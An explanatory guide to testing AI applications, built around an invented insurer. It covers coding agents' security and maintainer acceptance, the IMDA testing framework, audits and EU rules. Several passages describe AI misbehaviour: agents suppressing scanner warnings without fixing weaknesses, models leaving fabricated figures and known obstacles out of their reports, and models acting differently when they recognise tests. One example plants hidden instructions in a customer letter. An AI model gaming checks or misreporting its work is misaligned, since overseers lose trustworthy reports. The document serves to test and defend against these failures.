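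The insurer can't assume that any of these rates applies to its own code. Pearce and colleagues chose risky situations, and a function that subtracts an excess from a claim gives an attacker fewer opportunities than a login page. But the SusVibes result is recent and concerns code that worked. Kadam tested 13 current models and found that security generally improved with overall ability, so weak models don't fully explain the remaining failures.

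Warning the agent about vulnerabilities may not make its code secure. The original SusVibes study found that most working solutions were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. Kadam also found that techniques for improving security reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. If an agent can see a scanner's warnings, it may learn to remove the warnings without removing the weakness. The insurer should use at least one scanner that the agent cannot access and have a security specialist attack the parts of the code that handle logins, payments and personal data.

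People may also be less careful when they use an assistant. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues that Kadam cites, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think their code was secure.

### Would the owners accept the code?

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether code written by agents that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would also satisfy the people who maintain the software.

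METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They decided whether to accept each one, as they would in their normal work, and gave their main reason if they refused.

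Reviewers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had really accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate was

34% / 68% = 50%

On average, the adjusted rates were about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

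The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- The patch broke other code.
- The patch didn't properly fix the problem.

The types of failure varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 failed the automatic tests less often, but more of its patches were rejected for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fewer of these rejections. GPT-5 was considerably worse than the Claude models on code quality.

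Because maintainers might reject good code over matters of taste, METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level, and the gap between test results and maintainers' reviews stayed about the same.

However, this adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches, and METR's published margins leave out that uncertainty. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such work could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The model with 34% acceptance would have an adjusted rate of 63% if the true rate were 54%, and 43% if it were 80%.

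METR also lists several limits of its study. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected patch after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. No model was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to agents in late 2026.

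Scores on SWE-bench Verified have since risen much further. According to Kadam, the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026, after OpenAI had already abandoned the benchmark as flawed and contaminated. A score that high leaves the tests almost no room to distinguish good code from code that merely passes.

### Maintainability and speed

Maintainability problems may take months to appear. Kadam cites a study of projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The projects produced code much faster at first. That gain faded, but the increases in code complexity and in warnings from code-checking software lasted. Another benchmark, SlopCodeBench, has agents repeatedly extend their own programs, and the code usually becomes longer and less well organised. A test that stops after one change can't detect this, so the insurer could ask the agent to write the payment function, add a second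 amendment a week later, and then add a new type of policy. Reviewers would then compare the first and last versions.

Telling a model to write good code does not reliably improve the code. In Kadam's tests, such instructions increased maintainability warnings for every model when it had one attempt. Generating several versions and choosing the best worked better. But that costs more, and the extra attempts sometimes made the code less correct, so the insurer would have to rerun its hidden tests on the version it chose.

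More capable models wrote more maintainable code, but their code wasn't reliably faster. Speed is easy to measure. The team can run the agent's program and the existing one on the same set of claims and compare the time and memory they use. The set should be much larger than usual, because a slow method may work well on ten claims and fail on 50,000.

### Results by type of work

Agents can still do valuable programming. Engineers have used them to rewrite large programs in days. A rewrite suits an agent because the old program shows what the new one should do, so the agent can compare the two on thousands of inputs. A new feature has no such reference, so success at rewriting is weak evidence that an agent can build new features.

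The estimates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show how large such differences can be: 79% success at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. If a team gave an agent equal numbers of the two tasks, its overall success rate would be

0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 25% = 52%

That figure is too low for the first task and more than twice the real rate for the second.

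Agents also complete a smaller share of longer tasks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, without human help, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Comparisons between types of task need the same caution, since people may give agents only the easy examples of one type and harder examples of another.

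A deployer can avoid this problem by choosing past tasks at random within each type. Finding a gap as large as OpenAI's doesn't take many tasks. If an agent succeeded on 16 of 20 tasks of one type and 5 of 20 of another, the 95% confidence intervals would be 58% to 92% and 11% to 47%.

### When the agent's report leaves something out

An agent usually finishes with a short report of what it did, and a busy programmer may read that instead of the code. Suppose the insurer's agent can't open the file that lists the excess for each policy, so it makes up figures to get the program to run. It then reports truthfully that the payment function is complete and passes its tests, but it doesn't mention that it made up the figures, which is what the programmer most needs to know.

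OpenAI found a weakness of this kind in two models it released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the company's summary of its safety tests, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models behaved much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. But the newer models, though more capable, more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting their work.

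The insurer can check an agent's report as it would a summary, comparing each claim with the log of the agent's actions. If the agent reports that all tests passed, the log should show which tests ran and whether the agent changed or deleted any. The reviewer also needs to list the errors, missing files and abandoned attempts in the log, and then look for them in the report.

Real obstacles may be too rare to show how often an agent omits them from its reports, so the insurer can create some. It could remove a necessary file from each of 20 tasks and count how many reports mention that the file is missing. If all 20 do, the agent's true omission rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

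### A procedure for the deployer

1. **Choose recent internal tasks.** Draw them at random from each type of work, using changes that the team completed after the model's training data ended. Give the agent the original request and the code as it was then. If the team relied on a conversation that isn't in the request, add what was said.

2. **Write hidden tests.** Base them on the request, not on the team's own solution, and use mutation analysis to find gaps. Have a second programmer solve a few tasks independently. If the tests reject a correct solution, they are too strict.

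3. **Run the agent under realistic conditions.** Give it the tools it will have in use, but remove the later history of the code, where it could find the answer. Repeat each task several times if a failure would be costly.

4. **Check security, speed and the rest of the system.** Run all the existing tests, a scanner that the agent can't see, and a large set of data. Have a specialist attack the sensitive parts.

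5. **Hold a blind review.** The team that owns the code reviews the agent's changes mixed with changes by staff, without names or other clues to who wrote them. Reviewers record a reason for every rejection. The share of staff changes that they accept is the baseline.

6. **Compare the agent's report with its log.** Count a hidden obstacle as a failure even if the code is good.

Suppose the insurer does this with 20 tasks of each of three types, and the agent attempts each task once. Each column shows how many attempts passed that check and every earlier one.

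| Type of task (invented) | Attempts | Visible tests | Hidden and existing tests | Security and speed | Blind review | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a form | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Update a payment rule | 20 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Connect to an outside system | 20 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 55 | 43 | 38 | 31 | 29 |

The agent's success rate is 92% by the visible tests but 48% by the full procedure. The insurer could reasonably let the agent change forms, with a programmer reviewing each change as usual. For payment rules, it could improve the specifications and tests, then try again on fresh tasks. It should leave connections to outside systems to its own staff, because only three of the agent's 20 attempts were good enough to use, and the security checks alone ruled out four that worked.

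## Testing the whole application, using outside auditors and deciding on release

In the hypothetical insurer's tests, a quarter of the summaries of files with amended policies are wrong, but that result doesn't show which part of the application caused the errors. To keep costs down, the application searches the claim file for documents that seem relevant and gives the model only those. If the search misses the amendment, even a perfect model will report the old excess.

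### Testing outputs and components

Version 1.0 of the Starter Kit, published in January 2026 by the Singapore agency IMDA, divides testing into three steps. The organisation first identifies its risks and sets thresholds, then tests for those risks, and finally assesses the results. Testing starts with the application's outputs and moves on to its components.

An output test checks only the application's final output. A component test checks one part, either on its own or by switching it off to see how the results change. The insurer can run a component test on the search, using the 100 amended files it has already marked. The application's log lists the documents the search returned for each file, and a handler checks whether the amendment is among them.

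| Invented test of amended files | Files |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| The search finds the amendment | 80 |
| The search finds it and the summary uses it correctly | 75 |

The search succeeds in 80% of the files, and the summary then uses the amendment correctly in 94% of those:

0.80 × 0.94 ≈ 0.75

The search therefore accounts for 20 of the 25 wrong summaries and the model for five. Buying a better model would waste money, because even a perfect one would get 20% of amended files wrong with the current search, and the insurer's limit is 8%. With a perfect search, the current model would get about 6% wrong. To meet the limit with this model, the search would have to find about 98% of amendments (0.92 / 0.94).

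The 94% comes only from files where the search succeeded, which may be easier to summarise. The insurer can check this by giving the model the 20 missing amendments directly. If it summarises 19 of those files correctly, the search was the only serious problem. If it gets only ten right, perhaps because the amendments are faint scans that the model can't read either, a better search would fix only half of these failures.

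IMDA suggests measuring a search by its recall, the share of needed documents it finds, and its precision, the share of returned documents that are needed. IMDA recommends starting with recall, because models are generally good at ignoring irrelevant material. But returning more documents can confuse the model. If the insurer raised recall to 98% by returning more documents and the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 90%, about 12% of amended files would still be wrong. The insurer therefore has to repeat the output test after improving a component.

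A correct output can also hide a faulty component. If a loss happened before an amendment took effect, the summary will give the right excess even if the search missed the amendment. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a similar case at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The hospital's application reads reports of bowel examinations, extracts eight facts, such as the number of polyps, and recommends follow-up care according to US guidelines.

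SoftServe, a consulting company, compared the application's facts and recommendations with experts' answers for about 100 past reports. It also turned the guidelines into a program to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. But the same mistake could produce the wrong recommendation for another patient. SoftServe's program also didn't cover some unusual cases, so testers need to check their own rules too.

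The work took about 30 hours, and the results are confidential. The hospital hoped to eventually use the application without a person checking every summary. A test of 100 reports is too small to justify that, because even if it found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

### Choosing risks and the amount of testing

The Starter Kit covers five risks. The insurer's application could suffer from all of them.

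| Risk | Invented example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The summary gives the old excess | Compare summaries with files |
| Bias in decision making | The summary stresses doubts about a claim more when the customer has a foreign name | Change only the name |
| Undesirable content | The summary calls a customer a liar | Use files that contain angry letters |
| Data leakage | One customer's medical details appear in another's summary | Put a unique phrase in one file and look for it in other summaries |
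| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | A customer's letter contains hidden text telling the model to call the claim undisputed | Plant such text in test files |

The last example is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the application will read. Although only the insurer's staff use the application, this risk remains because customers write many of the documents it reads.

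IMDA recommends testing more kinds of input, and testing each kind more thoroughly, where a mistake would do more harm. Risk also rises when an application produces so much output that staff can't review it properly. A team that can't repeat every test can run the whole set once and then repeat some of them, such as those with borderline results.

In its advice on very rare failures, IMDA wrongly estimates that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that failure rate, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and a tester would need about 92,000 for a 99.99% chance. Few organisations could afford to have experts mark that many responses, so it makes more sense to look for rare and dangerous failures with targeted searches, and to block them with a fixed rule where possible.

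### How 17 organisations tested their applications

The hospital took part in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications tested included a bank's email generator, an airport chatbot and a recruitment tool. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, some only by selected people, so the pilot is mostly evidence about testing after release.

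Inaccuracy was the most common concern, with 15 applications. Breaches of rules specific to the application's use and harmful content came next, with nine each. Many testers combined several kinds of test input:

| Test inputs | Applications |
|---|---|
| Simulated users and unusual cases | 10 |
| Data specific to the application | 9 |
| Deliberate attacks | 7 |
| Ready-made benchmarks | 5 |

Testers didn't use benchmarks to check answers based on an organisation's own documents. They graded results using LLM judges for 13 or 14 applications, people for 13 or 14, and fixed rules for nine or ten (the counts in the foundation's text and table differ by one). Most tests used a few hundred cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data, by far the most common difficulty.

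AI Verify Foundation's *NCS X Parasoft* (2025) describes how NCS, a technology services company, tested whether its AI assistant improved existing Java code. The assistant rewrote a mature business system and an early prototype, using two language models. Parasoft, a testing company, scanned the code before and after the rewrite with its own product, Jtest, and counted the faults at three levels of severity. The assistant improved the mature code with little guidance. It needed more detailed instructions for the prototype, and the results were better when these included Jtest's findings.

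However, Jtest supplied the list of faults and also checked the result, so the assistant may have learned only to avoid Jtest's warnings. Parasoft scanned the code without running it, so the test couldn't show whether the rewritten programs still worked. Parasoft also sells Jtest, and one of the case study's main lessons is that companies should combine AI with tools like it.

IMDA and the foundation didn't ask to see test results, so the pilot shows how these organisations tested, but not how many faults they found or whether the tests prevented harm. One of its aims was to help start a market for outside testing, in which the testing firms have an interest. Organisations that join such a pilot are probably keener on testing than most, so its figures are a poor guide to what companies generally do.

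### Trials in the real workflow

A test set can't show what happens when busy staff use the application on current files. The insurer can find out in stages, starting with a silent trial. For several weeks, the application summarises every new file while the handlers work as usual, without seeing the summaries. Experts then mark a sample of the summaries.

The insurer receives about 960 files a week, about 38 of them with amended policies, so it would collect 100 amended files in less than three weeks. A silent trial can reveal problems that were absent from the test set, such as a new claim form or a slow connection to the policy database. Realistic inputs are also useful because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

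The silent trial doesn't show whether people will notice the application's mistakes, though many organisations rely on them to do so. In the pilot, a person reviewed the output of 12 of the 17 applications as part of the normal workflow. Hospital + Healthcare's *NHS hospital pilots AI in discharge summaries* (2025) describes a British trial in which an expert responsible for the patient fully reviews each AI-drafted summary before the hospital uses it. Requiring a review doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will find the errors. The quick annotators in Popov and colleagues' study, for example, missed most of the severe errors in translations.

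The insurer can measure how often its handlers catch errors by planting some. It puts 50 wrong summaries among 2,500 that handlers will review, so that errors stay rare, as in real work. Handlers who expected one summary in five to be wrong would probably check more carefully. A supervisor keeps a list of the planted errors and corrects any that the handlers miss before anyone pays or refuses a claim.

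Suppose the handlers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval is 46% to 72%. If they checked 48,000 summaries containing 960 errors, they would miss between about 270 and 520 of them at catch rates in that range. The insurer should report the catch rate for each kind of error, because handlers may notice nearly every wrong name but hardly any missing letters. They may also catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

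Recording how often handlers correct a summary, and whether they open the file, is also useful. If they rarely correct anything, the summaries may be excellent or the handlers may not be checking. The share of planted errors they catch shows which explanation is more likely.

Careful checking takes time, and people can misjudge how much time an application saves. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports that doctors believed they saved more than ten minutes on each hospital discharge summary, but the saving estimated from computer logs was about three minutes at most. The doctors also reported less burnout, possibly because editing a draft takes less effort than writing one from scratch. The trial recorded no severe harm, but that doesn't show what share of errors the doctors caught.

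In a limited release, handlers start using the summaries for real decisions. The insurer might give the summaries to one team that handles a tenth of the files and have a second person check every decision for the first month. It should choose an ordinary team, since enthusiastic volunteers may check more carefully than their colleagues. It should also set a stopping rule before the release begins, such as withdrawing the application if a wrong summary leads to a wrong payment that the second check misses.

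### Technical tests, process audits and independence

A technical test measures what an application does, while a process audit examines how the organisation built, tested and approved it. An auditor of the insurer's process might check who set the 8% limit, whether they did so before the test, and whether developers ever saw the holdout files. The test and the audit can give different results, because a well-run process can still produce a bad application and a careless team can produce a good one by luck.

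The insurer's own audit department or an outside auditor can do either kind of check. The audit department knows the business and can see confidential files, but its staff work for the company that wants to use the application. An outside auditor is freer to criticise but depends on the insurer for access.

| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Summaries that the insurer picked | Whether those summaries are accurate |
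| The working application | How it handles the auditor's own files, repeated runs and attacks |
| Logs and instructions as well | Whether the search, the model or another part caused an error |
| The full claims register as well | Whether the tested files represent the insurer's work |

Limited access was a common problem in the pilot. According to the AI Verify Foundation, confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions affected five tests, and four tests lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application. By contrast, Advai, a British testing firm, was able to refine its attacks on a fact-checking service because it knew how the service passed work from one step to the next.

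An independent auditor may also have conflicts of interest. The organisation under audit usually pays the auditor, and an auditor that reports too many problems may not be hired again. Some auditors also sell testing software or help to fix the faults they find, and may then have to judge their own work. The insurer can reduce these conflicts by agreeing a fee that doesn't depend on the result, letting the auditor draw the sample, having the report go directly to the board, and hiring someone else to fix the faults.

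A buyer also has little way to tell a competent testing firm from a poor one. Participants in the pilot asked for an accreditation scheme, and for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same application. But some testers were reluctant to reveal much about their methods, which makes their tests hard for others to repeat.

An auditor can reasonably certify a narrow statement. For the insurer, the auditor might certify that one version of the application made errors in 8 of 400 summaries of files without amended policies, so the true error rate is probably between 1.0% and 3.9%. The certificate would also need to give the date, the source of the files and the definition of an error, because a customer can learn almost nothing from a label such as "independently tested" without these details. The certificate wouldn't cover a later version or the letters that the insurer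 wants to translate into German.

### What EU law and ISO standards require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including some that companies use in hiring and lending. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act so that the duties for the high-risk uses it lists start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products on 2 August 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A system on the market before its date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it later, though special rules apply to public authorities.

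The delay covers the deployers' duties too. European Commission's *Article 26* summarises them. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign competent people to oversee the system
- monitor how it works
- manage the data they put into it
- keep its logs for at least six months
- report risks and incidents

Article 26 sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require deployers to test a system before using it. But overseeing a system properly would be hard without knowing where it fails.

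These rules may never apply to the insurer's application, which summarises home and motor claims. According to VDE, a German technology association, insurers must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights if they use high-risk AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The application probably falls outside that category, but the insurer should take legal advice before using it for anything else.

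Under the new regulation, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one can become its legal provider. The original provider must then disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes and give the new provider technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The rule doesn't help ordinary deployers, who still have to get this information by contract. The duty is delayed along with the other high-risk duties.

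The AI literacy duty already applies to deployers of all AI systems. They must take measures to help their staff understand the systems they use, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The insurer could train its handlers with real examples of the application's wrong summaries. The Act's bans and transparency rules also apply already, but they have little to do with internal summaries of claim files.

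ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's system for managing AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. A certificate applies to that system, so it doesn't show that a particular application is accurate. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the organisations that issue these certificates. It doesn't accredit firms to measure an application's error rate, which is what the pilot's participants wanted.

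### The insurer's decision

The application gets 2.9% of all files wrong, which is within the 3% limit. But it gets 25% of amended files wrong, which exceeds the 8% limit set for each named slice. Suppose it stays within that limit in every other slice.

IMDA warns that even a 99% pass rate can hide critical failures, and advises organisations to examine the failures before accepting a pass. The insurer has examined its failures and has four options. The table assumes that staff make mistakes on 3% of all files and on at most 8% of amended files.

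| Option | Wrong summaries a year | Meets the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff summarise every file, as now | 1,500 | Yes |
| The application summarises every file | 1,460 | No, 25% of amended files are wrong |
| Staff summarise amended files and the application does the rest | up to 1,120 | Yes |
| The insurer improves the search to find 98% of amendments, and the application summarises every file | about 1,120 | Barely, at 7.9% of amended files |

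If staff handle the 2,000 amended files, the application produces 48,000 summaries, of which 960 (2%) are wrong. The insurer gets this result by using the application for a narrower range of files, while keeping its 8% limit unchanged.

Improving the search would produce about the same number of errors and save staff 2,000 summaries a year. But the insurer would struggle to show that it had met the limit, because under the stricter rule of at most three failures in 100 files, an application with a true error rate of 7.9% would pass about 4% of the time. The insurer should aim for a much lower error rate. If the search found 99% of amendments and the model used 98% of those correctly, the error rate would be about 3%, and the application would pass about two times in three.

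The third option therefore makes sense for now, but it depends on the insurer identifying amended files before the application summarises them. The application's own search would miss 400 of the 2,000 amended files. The model never receives the amendment in those files, so 400 of the 500 errors would remain. The insurer should use its policy database instead and test how complete it is. If the database missed 5% of amended files, 100 would still reach the application and about 25 of those summaries would be wrong.

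The 2% error rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 8 errors in 400 files. The true rate could be as high as 3.9%, or nearly 1,900 wrong summaries a year. Showing that the rate is below 3% would take about 1,600 files, which the silent trial would supply in two weeks. At 15 minutes each, experts would need 400 hours to mark them. That much work is reasonable for an application that will write 48,000 summaries a year, but the insurer could also start with the limited release and mark those summaries as it goes.

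Someone outside the development team should make the final decision on release. That person can limit approval to files without amended policies, require handlers to check the summaries, and widen the release later if new tests support it.

### What to record and when to test again

The record of the decision should let another person repeat the test and see why the insurer accepted the result. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart doesn't prove that anyone oversees a system. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state what authority that person has, which events require action, and how to report problems.

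| Record | What the invented insurer writes |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Summaries of claim files without an amended policy |
| Version | The exact model, instructions, search settings and filters, and the date of the test |
| Test | Where the files came from, the size of each slice, the definition of an error and who marked the summaries |
| Thresholds | 3% overall and 8% in any named slice, with the date when the insurer set them |
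| Results | 8 errors in 400 ordinary files and 25 in 100 amended files, with margins of error and the results of component tests |
| Known limits | The search misses about a fifth of amendments |
| Oversight | Who checks summaries, who can stop the application and when they must do so |
| Decision | Who approved the release, on what conditions, and any objections |

The insurer should also keep the test files, outputs and marks, subject to its rules on personal data. Without them, it can't tell whether a later version has started to fail on files that an earlier one got right.

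A change to any part of the application can make earlier test results unreliable. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after significant changes, including a new model, new instructions or a new connection to another system. It notes that instructions written to fix one kind of failure can cause another, so testing only the repaired fault isn't enough.

| Change | New test |
|---|---|
| New model version | All output tests, with fresh expert marks |
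| New instructions | All output tests, including the slices that passed before |
| New search settings or document format | The search on its own, then all output tests |
| New insurance product or type of claim | New files from that work, with its own slices |
| Approval for amended policies | At least 100 amended files that developers haven't seen |
| Complaints about an unexpected error | A confirmed sample of similar files, which then joins the regular test set |

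Correcting a heading on the screen doesn't need all this. If the team isn't sure whether a change affects the summaries, it can run 100 old test files through both versions and check whether the facts in the summaries differ.

Because vendors may change a model without notice, the insurer should use a fixed version where it can and check regularly for changes. Suppose experts mark 50 random summaries every week, and the insurer investigates if four or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 2%, this would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate jumped to 10%, the check would have a 75% chance of raising the alarm in the first week and a 94% chance within two weeks.
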